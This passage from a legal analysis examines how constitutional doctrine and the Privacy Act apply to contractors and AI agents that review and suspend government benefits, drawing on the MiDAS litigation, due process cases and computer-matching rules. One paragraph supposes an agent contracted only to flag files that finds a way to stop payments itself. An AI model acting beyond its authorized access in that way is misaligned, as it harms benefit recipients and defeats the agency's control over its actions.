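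FAST and CSG remained defendants. Both argued that the agency had made the final decisions and had therefore caused any harm. Lawson rejected this argument in the March 2021 *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. CSG had helped write the request for bids, which called for a system that could decide all types of issues "without staff intervention". It had also recommended prorating earnings. CSG had suggested making the questionnaire clearer about the accusation of fraud, but the agency ignored that advice. FAST had configured nearly all of MiDAS and built the templates for its letters, though witnesses disagreed about whether FAST employees had helped write the text.

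Lawson reasoned that a company can be responsible for harm that officials inflict if their actions were foreseeable. He compared CSG to a probation department in an earlier case that had recommended a religious treatment program to a sentencing judge. The sentencing judge made the final decision, but it was entirely natural for him to follow the recommendation. FAST also argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. Lawson answered that "just following orders" is not a defense, and that the good-faith defense protects people who rely on a law that courts later strike down.

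The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* (2022) is the fullest judicial answer so far. Two companies had asked Judge Lawson to reconsider after he forgot to rule again on whether they were state actors. He found both "entwined" with the agency. Their employees worked beside state employees, used state email addresses and answered to a state manager, and staff at one of the companies, FAST, constantly asked agency managers to approve their work. FAST argued in its defense that it lacked final authority, but Lawson reasoned that the close supervision behind that defense helped make it a state actor.

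The order is less clear on public function. Lawson wrote that this category "plays no role here", but a few pages later he wrote that administering unemployment benefits is without question a power traditionally reserved to the state. His reasoning rests on entwinement, and his broad version of it could cover many technology contractors, since plenty of them have desks in government offices and government email addresses. Lawson acknowledged that, under *Rendell-Baker*, dependence on public contracts is not enough, so he looked for a close link between the state and the specific act that did the harm, which here was building an adjudication system that denied people due process.

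Another judge might rule differently. The order binds no other court, and at that stage Lawson had to draw factual inferences in the plaintiffs' favor. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, was stricter in a 2023 case about a vaccine mandate at the food company Smucker's. According to a summary by the Washington Legal Foundation (2023), an advocacy group, the court held that complying with federal law and having been a federal contractor do not on their own make a company's actions the government's.

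The Sixth Circuit considered MiDAS twice, both times on appeals by state officials, and its rulings concerned the officials. In 2019 it let one due process claim against them go forward. *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023) then ended the case for the last two officials, Moffett-Massey and a policy director. By then Lawson had refused to let the case proceed as a class action, and discovery had shown that none of the four remaining plaintiffs lost benefits they were still receiving. They had received notices with 30 days to appeal, and the state took their money only months or years later. The officials had qualified immunity from damages because no earlier case clearly established that this was unconstitutional.

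The claims against FAST and CSG were still pending in June 2023. No published decision since then appears to have settled whether they were state actors or ordered them to pay. The case therefore shows that a vendor can fail to defeat a constitutional claim before trial, but not that a vendor has lost one.

### Should vendors be bound when the agency already is?

Whether the vendor is a state actor can matter to someone who needs compensation, because the vendor may be the only defendant able to pay. Federal law generally does not allow damages suits against a state agency under Section 1983. The state did end up paying in *Bauserman*, but the settlement came nine years after MiDAS launched and depended on a 4-to-3 reading of Michigan's constitution. The vendor's status may matter less for stopping or fixing the software. The Constitution binds the agency whether or not it binds the vendor,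 and that was enough to stop the software in Arkansas, Idaho and Houston. An agency can also demand access, testing and repairs in its contract.

A stronger objection is that liability could drive suppliers away. Lawson noted that a private company acting under state authority does not get qualified immunity. After the 2023 ruling, the supervisors accused of approving the defective forms owed nothing, while the companies that had worked under the agency's supervision still faced trial. The agency had decided to treat silence as fraud before FAST became involved. A cautious company might raise its price to cover that risk or decline the work, and small firms would be affected most. Crawford and Schultz do not estimate this cost, which could be large. However, an agency learns something useful about an eligibility system if a company refuses to sell it because it might have to pay for unlawful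 results.

Plaintiffs often avoid the problem by not suing the vendor. *Williams v. City of Chicago*, filed in 2022, concerns ShotSpotter, a network of microphones with software that classifies sounds as gunshots. The case involves police alerts rather than files on people. Michael Williams spent almost a year in jail on a murder charge that rested partly on an alert, before prosecutors dropped the charge. He and another man sued the city and police officers over stops and arrests based on the alerts. They did not sue the company, so the case cannot settle whether it was a state actor.

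No appellate court appears to have held in 2025 or 2026 that a data or AI vendor was a state actor, but lawyers are preparing the argument. Blegen, in *The Blueprint for a Civil Rights Lawsuit against Government Surveillance Contractors*, proposes using Section 1983 to sue companies that work for state and local police, such as Palantir, which combines data from many sources into profiles. The plan does not extend to federal work because, as Blegen explains, the Supreme Court has refused to allow constitutional damages suits against companies that work for the federal government. Proving that a contractor is a state actor would therefore help a plaintiff much less if the contractor worked for the Social Security Administration than if it worked for a state or local agency.

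### The benefits hypothetical, three ways

Suppose the company in the benefits hypothetical runs the agent under contract. In one version, the agent only lists people who look ineligible, and an official examines each file before deciding. In another, an official approves the list as a matter of routine. In the original version, the agent stops the payments itself. The tests would probably give the following results.

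| Test | Agent advises | Official approves routinely | Agent suspends payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public function | Fails | Fails | Probably fails, though less clearly |
| Government compulsion | Fails unless the agency dictates whom to flag | Met if the agency's rules dictate the result | Met if the agency's rules dictate the result |
| Joint action | Probably fails | Could go either way | Probably met |
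| Entwinement | Depends on how closely the two staffs work | Depends on how closely the two staffs work | Likely, since the agent works inside the payment system |
| Delegated constitutional duty | Fails | Fails unless the company also handles notices or appeals | Arguable if the company controls whether notice comes first |
| Company created and controlled by government | Fails | Fails | Fails |

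A company that advises an agency has a good defense. In *Lucas v. Ulliance*, a Michigan case that FAST and CSG relied on, a contractor reported doctors who had broken the rules of a monitoring program, and a state department suspended their licenses without a hearing. The court dismissed the contractor from the case because the doctors had not alleged that it influenced the department's decision. That ruling was about causation, but a company's lack of influence over a decision also weakens any claim that it acted jointly with the agency. The recipient whose file contains another woman's wages has a claim against the official who believed the file, but probably has no constitutional claim against the company.

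Routine approval is the difficult scenario, and perhaps the most realistic one. On paper the official decides everything, but if she approves 400 suspensions in a morning, her approval resembles the clerk's order in *Lugar*. Lawson's reasoning about CSG points the same way, because it is natural for a busy official to adopt the recommendations of a system her agency bought for that purpose. A plaintiff would want to know how long the official spends on each case, whether she can open the underlying wage record, and how often she rejects a recommendation.

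When an AI agent suspends payments itself, the company is using a power it has only because the agency delegated it. That meets the requirement of actual authority in *Lindke v. Freed*, and the agency's own payment system carries out the decision. The company could still argue that *Rendell-Baker* protects contractors and that it only applied the agency's rules. The second argument could hurt the company, because a rule that dictates the result is the kind of state control the compulsion test requires.

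These distinctions give a vendor an incentive to insist on an official's click before every suspension, even if the click is meaningless, because it takes almost no effort and makes the company look like an adviser. Courts can prevent this only by examining how the review works in practice.

### Who answers for what the agent does

FAST argued that it could not be liable because MiDAS was not a "person", the word Section 1983 uses for a defendant. Lawson answered by quoting the Sixth Circuit's 2019 opinion: "MiDAS did not create itself." The same answer applies to an AI agent. Software has no legal personality, so it cannot own money to pay damages or be held in contempt for ignoring a court order. Crawford and Schultz allow that very sophisticated systems might one day need constitutional liability of their own, but point out that a judge would find it hard to give a robot an order. For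 now, the state actor has to be a person, a company or a public body, and the agent's conduct is attributed to whoever is responsible for it.

The agency is responsible for the suspension in all three versions, even if no employee made the decision, because the payment stops under its authority. Michigan law required the unemployment agency to "designate representatives" to examine claims, and Lawson thought MiDAS was clearly not one. Letting software decide may therefore violate a statute that requires a human, but the decision is still the state's.

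If the company is a state actor, it is responsible only for its own part. Lawson required separate proof of causation for each defendant, so a plaintiff would have to connect her loss to how the company configured, tested or monitored the agent. The developer of the underlying model is further removed from the loss and would probably argue, as SAS did, that its involvement was remote.

Under *Lindke*, responsibility depends on what the law or the contract authorized. Working through an employee's login does not change who is responsible, because a login shows only that someone could get into the system. An AI agent with no government mandate, such as one that a private user sends to fill in forms on an agency's website, does not become part of the government by having access.

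An agent may also do something nobody asked for. Suppose the contract allows the company's agent only to flag files, but the agent also finds a way to stop payments. The company would cite *Lugar* and call this a private abuse of a valid state procedure. The recipient would reply that the agency gave the agent the access it used, and that the mistake was foreseeable. She has a fair point, because the Social Security Administration's chief AI officer has said publicly that agents do things nobody expects, and a company that sells them for benefits work would struggle to claim it was surprised.

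## Which constitutional rights limit what is done with data the government already holds?

Even if a court finds state action in the benefits hypothetical, the recipient whose payment stopped still has to show that someone violated one of her constitutional rights. She might object that the agency joined her benefits file to wage and immigration records without asking her, or that it stopped her money without warning. She has little constitutional protection against the linking of her records and considerably more against the loss of her payment.

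### Informational privacy, a right the Supreme Court has only assumed

The obvious right to claim is informational privacy, the right to keep personal facts private. No clause of the Constitution mentions it, and people who claim it usually rely on the word "liberty" in the due process clauses. The Supreme Court has ruled on such claims three times, each time for the government.

In *Whalen v. Roe* (1977), the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a New York law requiring that the state health department receive a copy of every prescription for the most dangerous legal drugs. Clerks recorded details from about 100,000 forms a month on magnetic tape for a computer. Patients and doctors challenged the law. Patients feared that officials would brand them as addicts, and one family had taken a child off his medication for that reason. The justices accepted that people have an interest in "avoiding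 disclosure of personal matters" but thought New York had protected it well enough. The department kept the tapes in a locked cabinet, ran the computer with no outside connection, and destroyed the forms after five years. An employee who revealed a patient's name could go to prison.

Justice John Paul Stevens ended the *Whalen* opinion by warning about "the accumulation of vast amounts of personal information in computerized data banks". He wrote that the government's duty to prevent unwarranted disclosures "arguably has its roots in the Constitution", and he did not decide how the Court would treat a system without comparable security. Justice William Brennan added that central storage might one day require "some curb on such technology". Justice Potter Stewart disagreed with Brennan and saw no general constitutional protection for private information.

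Richard Nixon lost a similar claim four months later. A statute had given government archivists custody of 42 million pages of papers and 880 tape recordings from his presidency, and they had to screen everything and return the private items. In *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services*, the Supreme Court weighed that intrusion against the public interest in preserving the records and upheld the statute, partly because nobody could separate the private material without screening all of it. An agency could make the same argument for running an AI agent over a million files to find a few thousand ineligible people. But the archivists were looking for private material to give it back, whereas the agency would be using the agent to find reasons to stop someone's payments.

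The most recent of the three cases is the Supreme Court's *National Aeronautics and Space Administration v. Nelson* (2011). Twenty-eight employees of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs for NASA, objected to new background checks. One form asked about treatment for recent illegal drug use, and another asked their references for any "adverse information". Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the Court would "assume, without deciding" that a right to informational privacy exists. The Court held that the checks did not violate this right because the questions were reasonable for an employer to ask and the Privacy Act limited what the government could do with the answers.

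Alito declined to decide whether the right exists mostly because of how the parties had argued the case. The government had not asked the Supreme Court to hold that it does not, so nobody had briefed the question properly, and he thought judges should be cautious about due process claims that the text does not settle. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, would have held that the right does not exist. He noted that the employees' brief never cited the Constitution itself, and he thought informational privacy was a good idea for legislatures to enact. He also complained, fairly, that assuming a right for 33 years without confirming it leaves lower courts guessing.

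The appeals courts disagree about the right to informational privacy. According to a footnote in *Nelson*, the Second, Third, Fifth and Ninth Circuits balance the government's interests against the person's for at least some kinds of information. The Sixth Circuit protects only facts connected to a fundamental right. The D.C. Circuit has expressed "grave doubts" that the right exists at all, which matters because many suits against federal agencies begin in Washington. Shachar and Zubrzycki (2023), in *Informational Privacy After Dobbs*, find the right in the case law of all but one circuit. They also argue that *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the 2022 decision that ended the constitutional right to abortion, expressly left informational privacy intact.

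Even in a circuit favorable to her claim, the recipient would struggle. All three Supreme Court cases mainly concerned the risk that private facts would become public, and in the hypothetical her records never leave the government and its contractor. The Court has also required only modest safeguards. In *Nelson* it accepted the Privacy Act as sufficient protection despite the Act's many exceptions, and it did not require that people be able to sue over a disclosure. Her best reply is that *Nelson* concerned the government as an employer, which has more latitude than the government dealing with citizens at large. She could add that the patients, Nixon and the NASA employees all objected to handing information over, and that none of them challenged what an agency did years later with information it already had.

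The claim is stronger if an agency ignores its own written safeguards, because the Court relied on such safeguards when it upheld the programs. A pending suit over DOGE's access to personnel and Treasury databases may test this argument, though it concerns data access and not AI. The complaint includes a Fifth Amendment informational privacy claim, according to Captain Compliance's *DOGE Data Access Raises Privacy Questions as Federal Lawsuit Advances*. FedScoop reports that a federal judge in Virginia refused in July 2026 to dismiss the suit "at this time", which lets the case continue but does not establish a right to informational privacy.

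### Searching files the government already has

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), a search has usually meant an intrusion on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Opening a file that an agency lawfully holds is usually not a search, because courts reason that the person it describes can no longer expect to keep its contents from the government.

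Some of the clearest rulings concern DNA databases. In *Boroian v. Mueller* (2010), a man who had finished his probation objected to the government keeping his DNA profile and comparing it with samples from crime scenes. The First Circuit held that neither was a new search, because the profile gave only identifying information that the government had obtained lawfully. On that reasoning, an agency can run wage records it obtained lawfully through a new program every night without conducting a search.

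The third-party doctrine helps explain how the government gets so many records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer had no reasonable expectation of privacy in checks and deposit slips he had shared with his bank. *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) applied the same rule to the phone numbers a person dials. In both cases, the Court reasoned that the customer had voluntarily given the information to a company and took the risk that the company would pass it on.

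*Carpenter v. United States* (2018) limited the third-party doctrine. Police had obtained records showing which cell towers a robbery suspect's phone had connected to, and the Court held that getting seven days of such records was a search. It reasoned that the records revealed far more than a list of phone numbers, and that people don't really choose to share them because it is hard to live a modern life without a phone.

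The Supreme Court went further in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). Police investigating a bank robbery in Virginia had used a warrant to make Google identify phones that were near the bank at the time. The Court held in June that obtaining even two hours of this location data was a search, and left a lower court to decide whether the warrant made the search reasonable. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), an analysis from the University of North Carolina, argues that the ruling casts serious doubt on the third-party doctrine for digital information generally.

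### Does linking the records change the position?

Privacy advocates could build an argument from these decisions. A tax return, a Medicaid bill and an immigration file each reveal something limited, but an agent that joins them can work out who lives with whom, who is ill and who might be in the country unlawfully. The person never chose to share that combined picture, and federal law compelled her to provide much of the information in it. Advocates could cite a passage in *Chatrie*, where the government said it had taken only two hours of data and Justice Elena Kagan answered that the limit did little to protect anyone when officials could pick those hours from an "all-encompassing database".

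A case about stored data also offers some support. The National Security Agency collects messages of foreigners abroad without a warrant and inevitably picks up some from Americans. In *United States v. Hasbajrami* (2019), the Second Circuit held that searching those stored messages for a particular American's communications is a separate event under the Fourth Amendment, even if the original collection was lawful. The court compared the stored messages to a phone that police lawfully seize but may not look through without further authority. A trial judge later ruled that some of the searches in the case had needed a warrant.

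The analogy to benefits records is imperfect, because nobody in *Hasbajrami* had given the messages to the government. *Chatrie* is also different, because it concerned police getting data from a company, not an agency rereading its own files. Kagan wrote that whether something is a search "does not depend on what it finds", which weakens the argument from AI analysis. If opening two files is not a search, using software to infer a pregnancy from them does not make it one. Justice Neil Gorsuch's approach would not obviously help either. He would protect location data as a person's own "papers and effects", but the agency wrote most of what is in a benefits file.

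A court that ruled that linking records is a search would also need to limit the rule. A caseworker who checks an application against last year's wage report links two records, and it is hard to imagine a court requiring a warrant for that. Judges could require only that the linking be reasonable, and many eligibility checks would meet that standard. The argument that linking is a search seems strongest when an agency uses records for a new purpose, for example by giving medical records collected for disability claims to criminal investigators. So far the Supreme Court has not treated a new query of lawfully held administrative records as a search, and a plaintiff who relies on the Fourth Amendment alone will probably lose.

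### How much process before the money stops?

The recipient has a much better claim that the agency stopped her payments without due process. Once a person qualifies for a benefit under a statute, courts generally treat the continuing payments as a form of property, which the government may take away only through fair procedures.

How fair depends on *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). The Social Security Administration had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after officials concluded that he had recovered. They told him why and let him respond in writing, but he could get a full hearing only afterwards. The Supreme Court held that this was enough, and it set out three factors that courts still use:

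1. the private interest that the official action affects
2. the risk that the procedures will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of additional safeguards
3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards

The factors have no fixed weights. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before a state cut off welfare, because an eligible person might have nothing to live on while waiting. The justices distinguished Eldridge's case because disability insurance does not depend on financial need. They also thought medical reports were more reliable than the disputed personal facts in many welfare cases.

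*Goldberg* is the closer precedent because the payments in the benefits hypothetical go to people with low incomes. The agency would reply that a wage record is as objective as a doctor's report. That is true of the amount on the record, but the agent also had to decide whose wages they were, and it decided incorrectly.

### A worked example of the risk of error

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the agency pays 1,000,000 people, of whom 1% are ineligible. The AI agent catches 90% of the ineligible people and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else.

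| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ineligible | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Eligible | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| Total | 28,800 | 971,200 | 1,000,000 |

The agent is right about almost 98% of the files, but 19,800 of the 28,800 people it flags (69%) are eligible. Eligible people are so numerous that the 2% of them it wrongly flags outnumber the 90% of ineligible people it correctly flags by more than two to one. If 10% of recipients were ineligible, only about 17% of the same agent's flags would be wrong. A vendor's accuracy figure from one program is therefore a poor guide to how many people the agent would wrongly cut off in another.

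The agency would quote the 98%, and the recipient would quote the 69%. A similar dispute arose in *Mathews*, where the parties' error rates ranged from 3.3% to 58.6% depending on which decisions they counted. The Court called such statistics relevant but not controlling. For a system that suspends everyone it flags, the 69% seems the right figure because only flagged people lose anything.

If each flagged person receives $900 a month, suspending everyone at once would save $8.1 million a month in payments to ineligible people but withhold $17.8 million a month from eligible ones. The agency can repay the eligible people later, but that would not undo an eviction. If an employee spent half an hour checking each flag first, the work would take 14,400 hours, or about seven employees for a year. That cost is small compared with the money at stake, and most of the wrong matches should be easy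 to spot.

On these numbers, the Constitution almost certainly requires notice before the payments stop. Even Eldridge, who lost, had a chance to respond before his benefits stopped. The notice also has to be specific enough to answer. A letter that reads "our records show you are no longer eligible" would not help the recipient in the hypothetical, who does not know that the agent attributed another woman's wages to her. She needs the employer's name, the dates and amounts, and the details that led the agent to match the wages to her, so that she can reply that she has never worked there.

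Whether people are entitled to a hearing before their payments stop is a harder question, since nearly 20,000 hearings would overwhelm many agencies. But most people would not need one if an official read their replies and corrected the obvious mistakes. Under *Goldberg*, those who still disputed the facts would have a strong claim to a hearing before losing need-based support. The original hypothetical, in which the agent stops the payment and then prints a letter, would violate due process under either case.

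### Formulas that nobody could explain

Courts have applied these principles to software several times. None of the systems was an AI agent, and the problem was usually a calculation rather than a bad match, but the rulings concern the same kind of notice and the same risk of error.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities sued Idaho after the state cut their Medicaid budgets for care. When they asked why, officials said the formula was a trade secret, although the state itself had developed it. The Ninth Circuit agreed in 2015 that the notices were inadequate because they did not explain the reductions. The formula came out in the litigation and was flawed. The state had discarded about two-thirds of its original records, and in 2016 the trial judge held that the tool was too unreliable to satisfy due process. Better notices alone would not have fixed that problem,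 because the budgets would still have been arbitrary.

West Virginia lost a similar case. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes a 27-year-old woman with severe developmental disabilities whose funding fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a vendor began using a proprietary algorithm. She could no longer stay in her family home. The court objected that the vendor gave "no information" about the factors in the algorithm and no individual reasons for the result, so she could not tell what to contest.

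The Arkansas litigation over care hours shows why people need those details. During the case, the formula's designer and the lawyers discovered that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly, which had reduced the hours of hundreds of people. None of them could have found the error from the letters they received. Recipients challenged the notices in federal court on due process grounds, but a state judge issued the 2018 order that stopped the formula. The judge held that officials had adopted the formula without properly giving the public notice and a chance to comment. Because that ruling rested on state administrative law, the case is weaker evidence about the Constitution than people sometimes suggest.

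*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) dealt most directly with trade secrets. Judge Stephen Smith let the teachers' challenge to their secret scores go to trial, but he did not order SAS to publish its code. He reasoned that if a public employer makes important decisions with a secret formula that people cannot check, the remedy is to stop the employer from using it while letting the company keep it secret. He was also troubled that the district would not correct one teacher's score because that could change everyone else's. Even a teacher who proved a mistake might not get it fixed.

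That remedy makes sense for AI, because a trade secret protects a company from its competitors and should not relieve an agency of its duty to give reasons. The recipient in the hypothetical may not need the secret, since she would learn very little from the agent's source code and could quickly prove the mistake with the wage record. Secrecy matters more when plaintiffs challenge the whole system, as they did in Idaho, because they need test results and error rates that only the agency or its vendor has. The vendor of a large AI model may also be unable to explain a result even if it is willing to. Under Smith's reasoning, that would be a reason for the agency not to use the model for the decision.

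Due process has limits too. Smith rejected the teachers' separate claim that the formula was too irrational to use at all, because governments may use imprecise methods. In the challenges to Michigan's MiDAS system, the claims that got furthest were also about notice and hearings.

### Discrimination without intent

The agent may make more mistakes about some groups than others. Matching software can have trouble with people who changed their names at marriage, or with Spanish surnames that one database shortens and another does not. If most of the 19,800 wrong flags were for Latino recipients, those recipients might expect to win an equal protection claim. Through the Fifth Amendment, the Supreme Court applies essentially the same equal protection rule to federal agencies as to the states.

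But a plaintiff has to prove discriminatory intent. In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the District of Columbia police failed a written test far more often than white applicants did, and the Court held that this difference alone did not violate the Constitution. The Court made the intent requirement stricter in *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), holding that officials must have chosen a policy at least partly because of its effect on a group, and that knowing the effect would follow is not enough.

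Intent is hard to prove against any agency, and harder when software makes the decision. Katyal points out that an algorithm can produce worse results for a minority without its designer intending it. A plaintiff has a stronger case if someone gave the agent race as an input, because courts apply strict scrutiny to racial classifications whatever the motive. Otherwise she would look for emails or test reports showing that officials wanted the disparity. Under *Feeney*, a report showing only that they knew about the disparity and carried on would help, but probably not be enough.

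## What do the Privacy Act and other statutes require when a contractor or an AI agent handles federal records?

The recipient in the benefits hypothetical has only a weak constitutional objection to an agency combining her records, but a much stronger one under federal statutes, especially the Privacy Act. The Act prohibits an agency from stopping a benefit because of a computer match that nobody has checked.

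### A law against a national data center

In the 1960s the federal government considered building a computerized data center that would combine different agencies' records and probably identify people by Social Security number. The proposals caused a public outcry, and critical hearings in Congress ended them. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan recounts this history in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026). Her ruling, which is now on hold, found that the 2025 expansion of SAVE, the Homeland Security system for checking immigration and citizenship status, was unlawful. The ruling concerns linked databases, not AI.

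The Act's principles came from a 1973 report by a government advisory committee, and the surveillance scandals of the Watergate years gave Congress a reason to adopt them. President Ford signed the Act on December 31, 1974. *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government*, a 2026 report from the office of Congresswoman Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who wants to rewrite the law, says an early version would also have covered private data banks. Congress limited the final version to federal bodies. Trahan's staff also complain that the Act's design assumes records are kept in a file cabinet, an assumption clearest in its central definition.

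### Which records count

Most of the Act's duties apply only to a "system of records". The U.S. Code defines this as a group of records under an agency's control "from which information is retrieved" by a person's name, number or other identifier. The definition depends on how people look up the information, regardless of how sensitive it is. It covers a parking list that clerks search by surname but not medical notes that they find only by date. Courts look at actual practice, and in 1996 the D.C. Circuit held that the ability to search by name does not create a system of records if nobody uses it.

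The Privacy Act defines a record as any information about an individual that an agency maintains with a name or other identifier. "Individual" means a U.S. citizen or permanent resident. Someone on a student visa whose file is in the same database generally has no rights under the Act, although a 2015 law gave limited rights to citizens of certain countries. Agencies may also exempt criminal enforcement files from many of the Act's provisions, but not from its rule on disclosure.

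### Disclosure without consent

Under the Privacy Act, an agency may not disclose a record from a system of records to any person or other agency unless the individual it is about agrees in writing. The Act now has thirteen exceptions, which cover recipients such as Congress, the Census Bureau and anyone with a court order. Agencies rely most on two of them.

The need-to-know exception lets an agency share a record with its own officers and employees who need it for their duties. "Agency" can mean an entire department. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Overview of the Privacy Act* (2020), a guide to the case law, explains that Congress expected the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration to share records on this basis because both belong to the Justice Department. The Act requires agencies to keep an account of most disclosures and show it to the person the record is about on request,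 but they do not have to record need-to-know sharing, such as when an employee opens the recipient's file to do their job.

The routine-use exception lets an agency disclose a record outside the agency if it announced the use in advance and the purpose is "compatible with the purpose for which it was collected". Many courts ask for a "meaningful degree of convergence" between the two purposes, a phrase from a 1989 Third Circuit case. The White House budget office (OMB) took a looser view in 1987, accepting uses that are "necessary and proper". In the SAVE case, Judge Sooknanan refused to defer to OMB's reading and held that checking voters' citizenship was not compatible with the reasons Social Security had collected their data. If her approach prevails, an agency will not be able to make a new use compatible just by publishing a notice.

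### Accuracy, notice and access

The Act also requires an agency to keep only records that are relevant and necessary to a purpose set by statute or presidential order. An agency may not record how someone exercises First Amendment rights unless a statute or the person authorizes it, or the record falls within an authorized law enforcement activity. An AI agent that summarizes letters could easily break this rule, since a claimant may mention her church or union while explaining why she missed an appointment.

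When information could count against someone's benefits, the agency must collect it from that person "to the greatest extent practicable". In the hypothetical, nobody asked the recipient whether she had ever worked for the employer on the wage record, though that question would have exposed the mistake.

An agency must keep the records it uses to make decisions about people accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough "to assure fairness to the individual". The agency has to take reasonable care, so a mistake does not automatically violate this duty. The D.C. Circuit asks whether it was feasible, necessary and proper for the agency to check the information. An agency that was about to cut off someone's income would struggle to argue that checking was unnecessary.

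An agency that creates or revises a system of records must publish a system of records notice (SORN) in the Federal Register. The notice lists the kinds of people and records covered, the sources, each routine use and the access controls. The agency must give the public at least 30 days to comment before a new use begins. An agency that feeds a new source of data to an AI agent will often need a revised notice, but it may not need one to replace a program with another that reads the same records for the same purpose.

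People may see their records and ask for corrections. The agency must acknowledge a correction request within ten working days. If it refuses to make the correction, the person can ask for a review and then add a statement of disagreement to the file. This process helps the recipient in the hypothetical only after she learns that the file is wrong, and by then her payments have stopped.

### Checking a match before stopping a payment

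Congress amended the Act in 1988 to regulate computer matching. The rules apply to "any computerized comparison" of two or more automated systems of records, or of one such system with state, local or private records, if the purpose is to check eligibility for federal benefits or recover payments. That wording is broad enough to cover an AI agent that compares benefits files with another agency's wage records.

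Before sharing records for a match, the agencies must sign an agreement that states the match's purpose and legal authority, the data involved, the expected savings and the procedures for destroying the results. They must send the agreement to Congress and provide it to the public on request. A Data Integrity Board of senior officials at each agency must approve it. The agreement lasts up to 18 months, with one possible one-year extension.

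Subsection (p) is the most useful part for the recipient. An agency may not suspend, reduce or end a federal benefit because of a match until it has independently verified the information, told the person what it found and given her time to contest it, normally 30 days. To verify the information, the agency must investigate the amount of the income, whether she actually had it for her own use, and when she had it. A board can waive verification only if the data is highly reliable and concerns benefits that the other agency itself pays, which excludes wage data. In the worked example, someone would have to check each of the 28,800 flags before the agency stopped that person's payments.

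If the match falls under these rules, it is illegal for an agent to suspend payments first and send a letter afterward. It is less clear whether a second AI system could do the verifying. The statute requires "the agency" to verify and does not mention a human being. But running the same model again on the same two records would hardly be independent, and verifying the required facts usually takes a pay stub or a phone call.

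The rules have large gaps. They do not cover most matches that an agency makes using only its own systems of records, so an agency that has already imported the wage data could argue that it may compare that data with its other records. They also exclude matches that the Department of Health and Human Services makes to look for fraud, waste and abuse, which is one of the more likely uses of AI in Medicare.

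Congress specified in 1988 that nothing in the Privacy Act's computer matching amendments authorizes "a national data bank" that combines or links records held by different agencies, or the direct linking of their computer systems. An agency therefore cannot cite the amendments as its authority for a central database. People sometimes describe this as a ban, but the agency could still rely on another statute if it has one.

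### What the Act asks of contractors

A private company is not an "agency", so the Act does not apply to it directly. Subsection (m) partly fills the gap. When an agency contracts for the operation of a system of records to carry out an agency function, it must "cause the requirements of this section to be applied" to that system. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *24.102 General*, part of the government's purchasing rules, extends this to contracts for designing or developing such a system. Agencies usually comply by adding a clause to the contract. The Education Department's rule, in the eCFR's *§ 5b.12 Contractors*, requires such a clause whenever a company maintains a system of records for the department.

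The purchasing rules define "operation" to include collecting, using or disseminating the records. A company that runs an AI agent on the benefits database would almost certainly meet that definition, but a company that licenses a general-purpose model to that contractor and never handles the agency's files probably would not. A model developer that receives parts of files through an online connection and sends back answers falls between these cases. It uses the records in an ordinary sense, but it could argue that the contractor operates the system and that it only supplies a component.

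The U.S. Department of Justice gives examples of how courts have applied the Privacy Act to contractors. In 2020 a federal judge in Connecticut held that a contractor had no more right to disclose an agency's documents than an agency employee would have had. In 1996 a court found that the Act did not cover a community group because the group was not in the business of keeping records for federal agencies. A contract to investigate discrimination complaints also did not count as one to design or develop a system of records, although investigators handle sensitive files. As early as 1978, GAO reported that people did not clearly understand how the Act applied to contractors.

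In practice, the Act affects covered companies less than its wording suggests. Their employees count as agency employees for the Act's criminal penalties, which are fines of up to $5,000 for willful violations. But most courts allow civil suits under the Act only against the agency, so the recipient depends on the agency to enforce the contract and has no say in whether it does.

### Is giving a model access a disclosure?

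No published ruling appears to apply these provisions to an AI agent, so the answers have to come from their text and from cases about people, paper and older software.

Under the Privacy Act, disclosure can happen by any means of communication. An agency that sends benefits files to a company whose staff read them has clearly disclosed those records, and it needs consent or an exception to do so. Courts disagree about whether giving access counts as disclosure if nobody uses it. OMB has said since 1975 that it does. The U.S. Department of Justice reports that the Tenth Circuit has agreed, while the D.C. Circuit generally requires that someone retrieved the record. But the Tenth Circuit also held in 2011 that faxing papers to a machine where the wrong people might see them was not a disclosure.

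Under the D.C. Circuit's view, giving an AI agent access to a million files may not support a lawsuit until the agent opens some of them. Proving that it did should be fairly easy if the agency logs the agent's queries. By contrast, plaintiffs who suspect a person of improperly viewing records often have to rely on circumstantial evidence.

Where the model runs also matters. If it runs on the agency's own servers and only agency staff see the results, there is a good argument that there is no disclosure, because the record has not gone to a "person" or another agency. The general definition of "person" in federal administrative law lists individuals, companies and other organizations, and software is none of these. If the model runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor is a person and now has the data. The vendor could argue that its employees never look at the data, but this seems weak because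 OMB's definition covers the transfer of a record and does not require that anyone read it. The question is still open.

Agencies can often avoid this argument by publishing a routine use that allows disclosure to contractors. The dispute is then over whether the company is using the records for a compatible purpose.

### Can software need to know something?

On its plain text, the Privacy Act's exception for "officers and employees" who need a record for their duties does not cover an AI agent, because a program is neither an officer nor an employee. The sensible way to apply the exception is to treat the agent as an employee's tool and ask whether that employee needed each record the agent opened.

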